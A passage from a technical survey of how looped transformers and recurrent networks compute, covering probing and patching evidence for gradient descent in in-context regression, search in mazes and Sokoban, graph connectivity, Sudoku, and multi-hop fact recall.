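where η is the step size. One such step per loop would be a natural algorithm for a looped model.

In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) probed each loop of a transformer that reuses a single layer. The model sees 40 examples with 20 numbers in each x, and it predicts about as well as a standard 12-layer transformer with 12 times as many parameters. They trained a probe on the hidden states after each loop to recover Xᵀy, which appears in the first gradient step, and the least-squares solution. The probe took a weighted average of the states over all positions and passed it through a small network with one hidden layer.

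In the looped model, both quantities became easier to recover with each loop. In the standard model, they were easiest to recover around layer 10 and became harder to recover after that. As a control, Yang and colleagues trained probes on prompts whose hidden weights were always 1 and tested them on prompts with random weights. These probes did worse, so the ordinary probes must have used what the model had computed from the examples.

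By later standards this is weak evidence for gradient descent. The two targets, Xᵀy and the least-squares solution, are the start and end of the calculation. Xᵀy also appears in the direct formula for the solution, and any method that converges on the solution should make it easier to read over time. A test for one gradient step per loop would have to look for w(1) after the first loop, w(2) after the second, and so on. The control also doesn't measure how much of the calculation a probe with a hidden layer could do itself.

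Yang and colleagues concluded that the looped model imitates an algorithm only on inputs like those in training. When they multiplied the inputs by three, for example, it did worse than the standard model. This failure rules out a general-purpose solver, but not gradient descent with a fixed step size, which could fail in the same way because tripling X makes XᵀX nine times larger and the steps may overshoot.

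### What the theory adds

A proof published in 2024 comes at the question from the other side. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, worked out which weights give the lowest possible training loss in a simplified looped model. With n examples, the best model with L loops performs L steps of

w(t+1) = w(t) − (1/n) A Xᵀ(Xw(t) − y)

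This is preconditioned gradient descent. The matrix A rescales the gradient so that all directions converge at a similar speed, and in the best model it is close to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that, in one special case, idealized training gets close to this solution.

The result needs strong assumptions: linear attention, no feed-forward layers, many weights fixed at zero, and normally distributed inputs. The proof also requires 8Ld²/√n to be at most 1/2^(2L), where d is the number of entries in each x. Even with two loops and two entries, this means more than a million examples in the prompt. The theorem gives no guarantee for a model like Yang and colleagues', which uses 40 examples.

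*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) shows that the original bound on the looped model's loss was no better than the loss an unlooped layer achieves with one gradient step. It proves a stronger bound, under which a number of loops proportional to log d is enough to make the loss very small. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, shows that the best A can also rotate the gradient, so the optimum can differ from textbook gradient descent even in these simplified models. With two loops and two-entry inputs, the rotation appears once the prompt contains at least 15 examples.

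### Why matching error curves don't settle it

Another approach is to compare how fast the error falls, but different algorithms can pass through the same estimates at different speeds.

Suppose there are two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, so the hidden weight is 2. Then XᵀX = 5 and Xᵀy = 10. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the error each time. Newton's method instead estimates the inverse of XᵀX, which is 1/5. It improves an estimate m by replacing it with m(2 − 5m), then computes w = 10m.

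| Newton steps | m | w | Gradient steps to reach the same w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 1.875 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 1.992 | 8 |

Each Newton step doubles the number of gradient steps completed, much as pointer doubling does for hops on the ring. The same holds in more dimensions if both methods start in the same way. An error curve can therefore rule out one gradient step per loop. But neither the curve nor a readout of w after each loop would distinguish Newton's method from a model that runs more and more gradient steps in each loop. A better target would be the estimate of the inverse, which Newton's method has to store and gradient descent doesn't.

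*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compared ordinary transformers with several algorithms, matching each layer to the step of an algorithm that fitted it best. Newton's method was the closest match. This is good evidence that the models converge faster than one gradient step per layer would allow. It is weaker evidence about what each layer computes, because a layer could be matched to any step of an algorithm.

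In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted the learned algorithm from the weights of transformers with linear attention. They trained the models to fill in the missing block of a matrix, a task that includes regression. After removing unneeded attention heads and rounding the weights, they could describe each layer with three numbers and a short formula. The formula reproduced the model's internal values at every layer with a mean squared difference of at most 0.0006.

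The extracted rule combines features of both candidates. At each layer, it makes the large and small directions of the data matrix more alike, which resembles Newton's method, and then takes a kind of gradient step on the changed data. After Lutz and colleagues accounted for the size of the matrix, the constants in the rule were the same in every layer. Training therefore produced a repeated step even though the model was not looped and each layer had its own weights.

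*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still describes the experimental evidence for learned gradient descent as unclear. The small transformer trained in that paper fitted the least-squares answer better than the paper's hand-built solution could explain, so the trained model must do something beyond that solution. None of these three tests used a looped model. The method of Lutz and colleagues would be natural to try on a looped model, since it has only one set of weights to simplify and every loop would have to follow the same formula.

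## Search in mazes, graphs and Sudoku

A search has a set of explored cells or nodes that changes at every step, whereas a running product has one correct value at each position. The search frontier is the boundary between the explored part and the rest. Researchers therefore need a map of the whole maze or graph after each loop to compare a looped model with a search algorithm.

### Three searches in one small maze

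An example maze has eight cells. The route from the start S to the goal G is S–A–B–C–G. Two dead-end passages branch off it, A–D–E and C–F.

Breadth-first search starts at S. At each step, it adds every unexplored neighbour of the cells it has just reached. Dead-end filling starts with all cells open and closes every cell that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, until only the route remains.

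Repeated squaring uses a table with a row and a column for each cell. An entry is 1 if the two cells are at most k steps apart and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the table by itself and setting all positive entries to 1 doubles k. The search begins with k = 1, so the table already links S to A.

| Loop | Breadth-first search: cells newly reached | Dead-end filling: cells newly closed | Repeated squaring: cells newly linked to S |
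|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E, F | B, D |
| 2 | B, D | D | C, E, F, G |
| 3 | C, E | none | none |
| 4 | F, G | none | none |

Changing the maze also distinguishes the algorithms. A longer side passage delays only dead-end filling. A longer route delays breadth-first search by one loop for each added cell and repeated squaring by one loop each time the route's length doubles, but doesn't delay dead-end filling. If the maze has a circular passage, dead-end filling never closes it, because every cell in the circle has at least two open neighbours, but breadth-first search still finds a shortest route.

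The steps of dead-end filling are easy to see in a maze solver described in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026), because the solver's state is only a list of which cells are on. It starts with every open cell on, and each move turns off one dead-end cell until nothing changes. The starting point matters because the empty board has lower energy (the learned score that the search reduces) than the solution. A looped network's search is harder to see because the network holds many numbers for each cell.

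### What early maze solvers showed

The 2021 benchmark that supplied the running-parity task also contains mazes. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained looped convolutional networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 ones. After any iteration, the output head gives the probability that each pixel is on the route.

The published outputs for one maze come from a network trained with six iterations. By iteration 4, the output showed two candidate routes leading out of the start square. Confidence then rose along the correct route and fell elsewhere. The output matched the solution at iterations 7 and 8, but a few pixels flipped at iteration 9.

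This looks like a search that discards a wrong route, but the pictures don't show which algorithm the network uses. Dead-end filling keeps the cells on the route open throughout, so nothing in it corresponds to the rising confidence. Nothing in breadth-first search would favour two routes before it reaches the goal. The pictures also cover a single maze, and only the last iteration's output was evaluated during training. More iterations generally helped. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes, and some solved over 70 percent when they ran for five more.

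In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) mapped the hidden state instead of the output. Their network takes a maze as input and outputs only the first move towards the goal. For each cell, they measured how far the state after each iteration was from its final value. The region of settled cells, those close to their final state, grew with every iteration. In their example, the predicted move was uncertain until iteration 10, when the region around the start settled and the network predicted the correct move, "down".

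Such a map shows when a cell's state stops changing but not what the state contains. As with running parity, a convolutional network will always have some kind of frontier, so the frontier's direction is more informative than its existence. Breadth-first search should settle cells outward from its starting point, and dead-end filling should settle the ends of side passages first.

### The dead-end-filling test

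Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, compared two later maze solvers, DT-Net and PI-Net, with dead-end filling. Both learned from 50,000 mazes of 9×9 pixels. DT-Net receives the maze again at every loop and is trained to make progress from intermediate states. PI-Net is trained to reach the same result from different starting states.

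The training mazes had no circular passages, so every correct method gives the same output on them. Knutson and colleagues therefore removed walls at random to create circles. DT-Net left the circles in its answers, as dead-end filling does. Its final output matched that of dead-end filling in 98.8 percent of about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without circles, including mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. These shared errors are the best evidence that DT-Net uses dead-end filling, since a breadth-first search would not make them.

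PI-Net's low agreement understates its resemblance to dead-end filling, because a single wrong pixel counts as a disagreement. Its outputs often looked like those of dead-end filling with a few segments missing.

Knutson and colleagues also tested DT-Net and PI-Net on mazes where the start could have more than one open neighbour. In training, it always had exactly one. On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100 to 72 percent and PI-Net's from 100 to 94. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, so DT-Net behaves like that algorithm only when the start resembles those in its training data.

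Knutson and colleagues use the word "emulate" for agreement in final outputs and treat agreement at each step as a stronger finding. They credit a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and colleagues with some evidence of step-by-step agreement for DT-Net. In the eight-cell maze, dead-end filling closes E before D, but a network that closed D first, or both cells at once, would end with the same cells open and pass the output test. A test of the steps has to compare the network's open cells with the algorithm's after every loop, preferably in mazes with long side passages, because a block with several layers could close several cells per loop.

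Dead-end filling stops changing the maze when no dead ends remain, but DT-Net's hidden state kept changing after its output had settled. After 3,000 loops, the state was still alternating between two points on 79% to 100% of mazes, depending on their size, and between two closed curves on a few others. The answers were still correct. A rule that stops the network only when its state stops changing would therefore never stop DT-Net. PI-Net always reached a fixed point but made mistakes on large mazes.

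Including even a small share of mazes with circles in the training data greatly improved DT-Net's accuracy on such mazes, but the retrained networks did worse at extending their method to larger mazes. The training also did not produce a clearer algorithm, and Knutson and colleagues could not match the retrained networks to any known procedure.

### Plans in Sokoban

The clearest view of a search in progress comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. These networks have three convolutional layers with memory and run them three times before each move. Each run, called a tick, uses the same weights, so it corresponds to a loop. The state also carries over from one move to the next. The networks are trained with rewards for playing well, without any example plans.

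*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) trained a linear probe on the 32 numbers a layer holds for each square. The probe predicts which direction, if any, the player will next push a box off that square. With just 160 parameters, it did far better than a probe given only the board, so it was using something the network had computed.

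To watch the plan develop, Bush and colleagues held the player still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. They applied the probe after each tick and compared its predictions with what the player later did. Averaged over 1,000 games, the predictions improved over these ticks. In individual games, parts of the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Sometimes a longer route replaced an obvious but blocked one. Based on these examples, they compare the process to a parallel search from both ends.

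Another experiment tested whether the network uses the plan. In specially built levels, adding the probe's direction vectors to the state steered a box along the longer of two routes 56 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random vectors.

A plan that affects behaviour may not come from search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found strong evidence for such a plan but "very limited evidence supporting search". The probes showed plans changing over time, but they didn't show that the network held several plans at once or had any way of choosing between them.

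Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network and found both in its weights. Individual channels hold the plan, so the team did not need probes. A channel is one of the numbers the network stores for every square. A high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right.

The weights between these channels carry out the search:

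- Some weights copy a high value to the next square in the same direction, and others allow the path to turn. Separate sets extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets.
- Walls add negative values. The same weights spread these values back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps.
- Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible after the first tick, and one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. Erasing the memory of the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

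This account goes further than the maze readouts because the repeated operation is visible in the weights. A path grows by a few squares per tick, so the account still doesn't give one step per loop. The network tends to take the shorter route because that route connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues studied one network closely and found the same kinds of weights in four others.

### Connectivity and the choice of training graphs

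Attention can link any two nodes directly, so transformers don't have to search one neighbour at a time. In a simplified attention layer, the output is a product of three copies of the current state. If each copy links nodes up to k steps apart, the product links nodes up to 3k steps apart. Reach therefore triples with each layer, to 3, 9 and then 27 steps, which is slightly faster than repeated squaring, which doubles it.

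Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied when training finds this method. Their models, whose layers have separate weights, predict for every pair of nodes whether a path connects them. Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for all graphs whose connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart. If its weights are nonnegative, it can't be right on every graph with longer distances.

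Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new random graphs. But on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they almost never got every pair right. The longest distance in a chain is nine steps, which two layers can cover, so a lack of depth doesn't explain the failure.

Ye and colleagues trace it to the training graphs. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the model to reach by combining links, it can still get the right answer with a heuristic, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many links. Training on graphs with such distant pairs strengthens this heuristic, while training on disconnected graphs weakens it, because it wrongly predicts connections between their separate parts. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the model's reach, ordinary two-layer transformers solved the chains too. Models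 trained only on very short distances failed on longer ones.

Their evidence comes from weights and final predictions. In the simplified models, they split each weight matrix into a part that combines links and a part that counts them, and tracked both during training. This provides evidence about the method, but it doesn't measure the state after each layer.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* does show what happens after each loop. The model repeats one simplified attention layer, without the usual softmax or feed-forward network. It starts with a matrix P, in which each node's row gives some weight to the node itself and some to its neighbours. After t loops, the state is

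H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − E)

where E spreads the weight evenly over all nodes and γ is a number that training determines. If γ were 1, each loop would simply cube the matrix. Training usually makes γ slightly smaller, because the links have not fully spread by the last training loop and shrinking the graph-dependent part reduces the remaining error.

That small compromise grows with every loop. With γ = 0.999, the graph-dependent part keeps 99 percent of its strength after three loops, 69 percent after six and less than 4 percent after eight. Eventually the even spread dominates, and separate parts of the graph look connected.

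In the main example, a model trained with three loops on chains of four nodes was tested on chains of 16. It classified every pair correctly after six loops, but missed connections with fewer loops and predicted false ones with more. The ends of a 16-node chain are 15 steps apart and the model can span 27 steps by loop 3, so the information had arrived well before the answer was right. The readout marks a pair as connected only when a value passes a threshold, and the weight needs more loops to spread evenly enough for the value to pass it.

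The same fixed readout applies after any number of loops, so intermediate states can be read without a trained probe. Because the formula gives the whole state at every loop, the match with repeated cubing is much closer than the match between DT-Net and dead-end filling. However, this result holds for a very simple model with a symmetric starting point and idealized training.

### Sudoku: guessing or searching?

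In Sudoku, where there is no path for a frontier to follow, a solver can rule out digits that conflict with a row, column or 3×3 box. This should gradually reduce the digits possible in each empty cell. Alternatively, the solver can fill the grid and then repair the conflicts, which should produce complete grids with fewer and fewer conflicts.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small looped network. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, HRM had solved 55 percent of a set of very hard Sudokus. Ren and Liu treated each pass through its main loop as one step and applied the output head after every pass.

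Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly from loop to loop. On individual puzzles, it dropped quickly at first, stayed level for many loops and then fell to zero within one or a few. The average was smooth because the sudden drop came at different loops in different puzzles. Claims about what each loop does therefore need error curves for individual puzzles.

Ren and Liu also plotted the path of the hidden state in the two directions in which it varied most. The network solved some puzzles almost at once. In others, the state stayed near one point before jumping to the solution, kept moving without settling, or settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer. For one puzzle, they started the network from many different states. The state moved to the closer of two fixed points, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. When it started near the right one, it needed only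 one or two loops to get there.

Even when a puzzle was missing only one row or one cell, HRM kept a correct answer stable only about 75 percent of the time, and it never found the answer to some puzzles with one empty cell. The model can overwrite the digits it receives, so it could spoil a nearly complete grid.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning, because it takes the first fixed point it reaches and most loops make no real progress. They raised its accuracy from 55.0 to 73.2 percent by running it on nine versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and taking a majority vote. Adding training on easier puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the model raised accuracy to 96.9 percent.

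The failures on easy puzzles are weak support for this view, because they seem to come from the training data. HRM had trained only on very hard puzzles. Adding copies of those puzzles with some of the missing digits filled in removed the failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 59.9 percent.

The benefit of repeated attempts isn't evidence for guessing in particular either, because a local search, which changes a grid to reduce its conflicts, can also get stuck and benefit from a new start. Ren and Liu suggest something similar. They counted conflicts as repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes, and found that the wrong fixed point in their example was a shallow minimum of this count. On the way to the right fixed point, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero. They caution that this doesn't show that HRM minimizes conflicts.

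A third possibility is that HRM makes progress during the plateau that the output head can't show. HRM could rule out digits without changing the most likely digit in any cell until one cell is settled and others follow. In the ring puzzle, the output head also often showed only the final answer, while probes could read the earlier steps. The lingering hidden state is only partial evidence against this explanation because a plot of two directions can miss small changes in the others.

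Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, offer some evidence of a more orderly process. They found that HRM's output already contained much of the solution after the first step, and that its state on Sudoku kept changing over several steps. When they disturbed the state at a single cell, 37 percent of the resulting change in one part of HRM's state stayed within the same 3×3 box, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. They interpret repeated updates as local changes that build up into a solution. This is consistent with a solver that uses the constraints, but measuring where a change travels doesn't identify the rule the model applies. The early partial solution agrees with the quick first drop that Ren and Liu saw.

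HRM's training makes visible step-by-step progress less likely. Every loop has to produce the complete solution, and the training signal from each loop doesn't reach earlier loops, so training doesn't reward a loop for preparing the next one.

"Guessing" therefore describes the outputs reasonably well, but it has not yet been established as the method. Probes for the digits still possible in each empty cell could help determine the method. If those sets of digits shrink during the plateau, the model is eliminating digits without showing this in its outputs. If they stay the same until the sudden correction, guessing and local search become more likely, and the number of conflicts in successive grids could help distinguish the two.

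## Multi-hop questions answered from stored or given facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model can combine the facts that John Lennon performed *Imagine* and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. This is a two-hop question, and Lennon is its bridge entity, the result of the first hop and the starting point of the second. Longer chains resemble walks on the ring, but each link has a label such as "spouse". The model may also have to recall the links from its weights, whereas the ring puzzle's prompt contains them all.

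In experiments, such a question is usually a start entity followed by one token for each relation. If a model combines the two facts, the bridge should become readable first, at the first relation's position, where the input so far contains everything needed for the first hop. The answer should become readable later, at the second relation's position. A model that has memorized the whole question can answer without the bridge.

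### Why untied models fail at the second hop

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, using 200 relations. They trained an untied eight-layer model on every fact by itself and on two-hop questions that combined facts from 95 percent of the set. The remaining 5 percent never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

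The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new questions about the combined facts. It became almost perfect on these questions after training for about 50 times as long, a delay known as grokking. It never learned to answer questions that joined two isolated facts, even after two million steps.

The logit lens and patching showed that the model finds the bridge entity by layer 5 and looks up the second fact in the layers above. Those layers have their own weights, so they need a second copy of each fact they look up. Training creates this copy only for facts that serve as the second hop of some training question. Isolated facts never do, so the model can't use them as the second hop. The same kind of model did handle isolated facts when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It can look up both ages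 in the lower layers at the same time, so one copy of each fact is enough.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the two hops separately on the same kind of graph in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. An untied model eventually succeeded when only the first fact was isolated, but failed when only the second was. They explain this slightly differently. When a prompt asks for a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers are never trained to look up that fact from a bridge.

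Looping removes the obstacle under either explanation, because the block that recalls Lennon's spouse from a simple question in loop 1 runs again in loop 2, when the bridge is in place. With a four-layer block looped twice, Zhang, Wang and colleagues got 97 percent accuracy when only the second fact was isolated and 84 percent when both were. A more modern design got 83 and 54 percent.

### Three stages of training

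Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on a graph of the same size. Looping a four-layer block twice was enough for a model to learn to combine isolated facts, and looping it four times reduced the training needed from 7,000 passes through the data to about 2,000. The researchers applied the logit lens after every layer of the two-loop model at three stages of its training.

| Stage | Bridge, at the first relation | Answer, at the second relation |
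|---|---|---|
| 1. Memorization | not reliably readable | readable for training questions |
| 2. New questions about combined facts | readable | readable in deeper layers than the bridge |
| 3. Questions about isolated facts | readable | readable for isolated facts too |

An untied eight-layer model with the same effective depth went through only the first two stages. For isolated facts, its bridge became readable but the answer never did. The first row also shows why correct answers to training questions aren't evidence that a model made two hops.

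Kohli and colleagues then used activation patching to find when the bridge affects the answer. They corrupted the start entity and the first relation, restored the original state at the first relation's position after a chosen layer, and measured how far the original answer recovered. With combined facts, the bridge became readable around layer 5, and restoring the state there helped recover the answer. With isolated facts, the untied model's bridge appeared only from layer 7 on, which left almost no depth for the second hop. In the looped model, restoring the state after any layer of the first loop affected the answer, and the whole second loop remained for the second hop.

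A missing second copy of the fact seems to be a more important cause than a late bridge. Wang and colleagues found the bridge in place at layer 5 even for isolated facts. The untied model of Zhang, Wang and colleagues also answered questions with an isolated first fact, which it could not have done if the bridge always came too late.

### A readable bridge may be unusable

A looped model can find the bridge in one loop and still fail to use it in the next. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a two-loop model on two graphs with no entities in common. Training included two-hop questions about only the first graph, so the model saw the second graph's facts only individually. After loop 1, the logit lens gave the right bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 on both graphs. Yet the model correctly answered only 71.1 percent of new questions about the first graph and 8.3 percent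 about the second.

The cause was the format of the bridge. In loop 1, the block looks up facts from token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the input. The state that held the bridge after loop 1 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the bridge's embedding. Fu and colleagues therefore changed this state between the loops, without any retraining:

h ← (1 − α)h + α · norm(e)

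where e is the embedding of the token that the lens ranks first. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. With α near 0.5, it approached 100 percent on both graphs. The lens already identified the bridge, so the change added no information about which entity it was and only put it into a format that the block could use.

The bridge test can therefore show that the first hop has happened even when the second fails. Similarity to the embedding may predict success better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.68 after the first loop of their looped model, which handled isolated facts fairly well, and 0.35 at the same depth in their untied model.

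### Chains of up to 25 hops

Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains, adding one hop whenever accuracy reached 95 percent. Models trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80, but when the researchers patched one position at a time in a 60-hop example, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. Chains from different starting points can merge, so the last relations may almost determine the answer. The researchers rebuilt the graph, with 200 entities and ten relations, so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one and chains can't merge. On this graph, a model with six loops learned chains of up to 13 hops, one with eight loops learned up to 16, and one trained with a varying number of loops, from two to eight, learned up to 22.

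Kohli and colleagues studied how too many loops worsen these models' predictions by measuring the margin between the correct entity's score and the highest score of any other entity. At every chain length, the margin rose to a peak and then fell as the loops continued. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make those answers wrong. The margin fell more slowly in the model trained with varying loop counts, and feeding the input back in at every loop didn't prevent the decline.

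They also tried Huginn's stopping rule, which often stopped the model too early because the output probabilities could stay nearly the same from one loop to the next while its prediction was still uncertain. Also requiring a confident prediction worked better.

Massoli and colleagues trained a separate probe on these models for each loop, layer, hop and token position. Each intermediate entity became readable in turn, at the position of the relation that leads to it. At the answer position, the output head rarely produced these entities. At any loop, it produced the start entity or an early intermediate entity in at most 6.7 percent of the 6- and 12-hop chains tested.

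In the model trained with six loops, the first entity of a ten-hop chain was typically readable after loop 1, the first three after loop 2, the first five after loop 3 and the first eight after loop 4. Among the first ten entities of 20-hop chains, later entities likewise became readable at later loops. The longest chain the model could answer also grew by two or three hops per loop, reaching 13 hops at loop 6.

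This pace roughly fits the rule from the running products that speed is about the training length divided by the number of loops. Solving 13 hops in six loops requires 2.2 hops per loop. Models trained with varying loop counts had up to eight loops, so they needed only 1.6 hops per loop, and they averaged 1.7 to 1.9. After further training on chains of up to 19 hops, which requires 2.4 hops per loop, they solved two or three more hops with each loop.

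### Current and next entities in the same state

To see how the six-loop model moves from one entity to the next, Massoli and colleagues tracked the fourth and fifth entities in 1,069 chains. They measured how much of the variation between states each entity's identity explained, beyond what shuffled labels explained. Between the end of loop 2 and the end of loop 5, the fourth entity's score rose from 0.05 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.42, while the fifth's rose from 0.003 to 0.40. The states therefore encode both entities for several loops, and the fifth's score never exceeds the fourth's. These figures cover a single transition in selected chains, so other hops may differ.

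A patching experiment tested whether later loops use the entity that the probes find. Massoli and colleagues took two ten-hop chains with different starting points but the same remaining relations. They then replaced part of the state at the position of the last readable entity:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

P keeps only the 199 of 768 directions that the probe uses to tell entities apart. If later loops continue from this entity, the model should give the donor chain's answer. The control is a change of the same size along 199 random directions.

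| Start of loop | Entities readable | Donor's answer after patch | After random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 97.2% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 94.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 79.1% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 8 | 88.4% | 20.8% |

After one more loop, the probes found the donor chain's next two entities in 81 to 98 percent of cases and its third in 31 to 71 percent, while their readings of the fourth hardly changed. One loop therefore carries the change two or three hops forward, which matches the pace measured by the probes. When the donor had reached the same entity by a different route, the model still gave the original answer in over 99.5 percent of cases. Later loops evidently depend on which entity the chain has reached and hardly at all on how it got there. All the patches were made in one trained model.

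### Recall can fill the available loops

The loop at which a fact becomes readable also depends on how the model was trained. Massoli and colleagues trained other looped models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of a person's birthplace or employer were readable after loop t:

M(t) = H₀ − CE(t)

H₀ is the number of bits needed to pick one of the possible values, which is 7.64 for 200 cities. CE(t) is the prediction loss, in bits, of a lens fitted to loop t. With four loops and 20,000 people, M reached 95 percent of its final value about halfway through the loops, while with 100,000 people it reached that level 94 percent of the way through. Models with eight loops needed nearly twice as many loops to reach the same point as models with four, although they stored the same facts.

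In all eight configurations tested, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop when the model was trained on its prediction after every loop, with a separate normalization for each loop. So if the information becomes readable only in later loops of a model trained on just its final prediction, that doesn't mean recalling a fact takes several loops.

### Which questions Ouro gets right only in later loops

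Ouro's training does score the output of every loop, but the first loop still gets many two-hop questions wrong. In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) gave Ouro short scenes with four people, four boxes and four colours. A scene might include the facts that Bob has box D and that box D contains blue, followed by the question "What color is in Bob's box?" Box D is the bridge between the two facts. Mu and Wang also asked about each hop separately. After each loop, they took the most probable of four candidate answers as the model's answer. The table shows the percentage correct over 400 scenes.

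| Model and question | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, two-hop | 58.3 | 76.3 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| 1.4B, person to box | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.4B, box to colour | 95.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| 2.6B, two-hop | 65.3 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| 2.6B, person to box | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2.6B, box to colour | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

The questions that are wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3 are thus mostly ones where the model can already find each fact but can't yet combine them. Mu and Wang check this scene by scene. For each question, δ is 1 if the answer changes from wrong to right between loops 1 and 3, −1 if it changes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The gain specific to combining facts is

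G = average of [δ(two-hop) − the larger of the two one-hop δs]

A scene adds a full point only if the two-hop question improves and neither one-hop question does. G is 28.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 33.0 for the larger one, compared with total gains of 35.5 and 34.2 points. Better recall of single facts therefore explains little of the total gains.

### How later loops redirect retrieval

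At the position where the model answers, the attention query determines which earlier positions supply information. Mu and Wang saved the queries from loop 3 and inserted them into loop 1, at the same position and in the same layers and heads. Everything at earlier positions kept its loop-1 value. Of the questions that were wrong at loop 1 and right at loop 3, this corrected 89.8 percent in the smaller model and 96.9 percent in the larger one. Queries from a different scene corrected 23.7 and 20.6 percent, about as many as guessing would.

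To test whether the queries simply carry the answer, Mu and Wang inserted queries from a donor scene in which the same person has a different box. For example, in the original scene Bob has box D, which contains blue, and box A contains green. In the donor scene, Bob has box A, which contains red. The inserted queries should produce red if they carry the answer and green if they carry the bridge, box A.

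| Colour chosen in loop 1 after the swap | 1.4B | 2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original scene's colour for the donor's box (green) | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Colour on the line where the donor's answer stood | 26.2% | 34.8% |
| Original answer (blue) | 15.5% | 9.0% |
| Donor's answer (red) | 13.3% | 8.2% |

The most common answer is the one that a search for the donor's box would give, but it makes up less than half of the answers, and the larger model also seems to search partly by line position. The rescue is limited in the smaller model too. Inserting the queries changes which of the four colours ranks highest, but the model would not output any colour after loop 1 if its output weren't restricted to those four.

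Keeping the query at its loop-1 value through the later loops removed the whole two-hop gain in both models. Mu and Wang also froze the query on a question that names the bridge, "What color is in box D which Bob has?" In the larger model, this lowered the score by 35.0 points on the two-hop question and by only 4.8 on the one that named the box. In the smaller model, the drops were 38.2 and 21.2 points, so the later queries also help with ordinary lookup there.

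Later loops need to update the information that attention reads from the two relevant facts, as well as the query. Freezing that information also removed the gain. But inserting the loop-3 version of those facts into loop 1 corrected only 26 to 33 percent of the failures. Mu and Wang suggest that the updated facts may help build the later queries, but they didn't test this.

The evidence is much weaker for questions about real passages from Wikipedia. Later queries corrected 33.6 percent of the larger model's failures, while queries from another question corrected 19.4 percent. The difference was smaller on a second set of questions. In the smaller model, later queries made almost no difference, although looping raised its accuracy by 15 points. Swapping queries between questions didn't redirect the larger model to the other question's bridge.

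### Agreement across different tasks

In all three studies, changing an intermediate result changes the answer that later loops produce, but the evidence about the bridge differs. Kohli and colleagues and Massoli and colleagues read the bridge directly from the state, in small models that had to recall every fact from their weights. Mu and Wang gave Ouro, a pretrained model, the facts in the prompt and inferred the bridge from what the queries retrieved, without probing for it. Their experiments don't show where Ouro computes the bridge.

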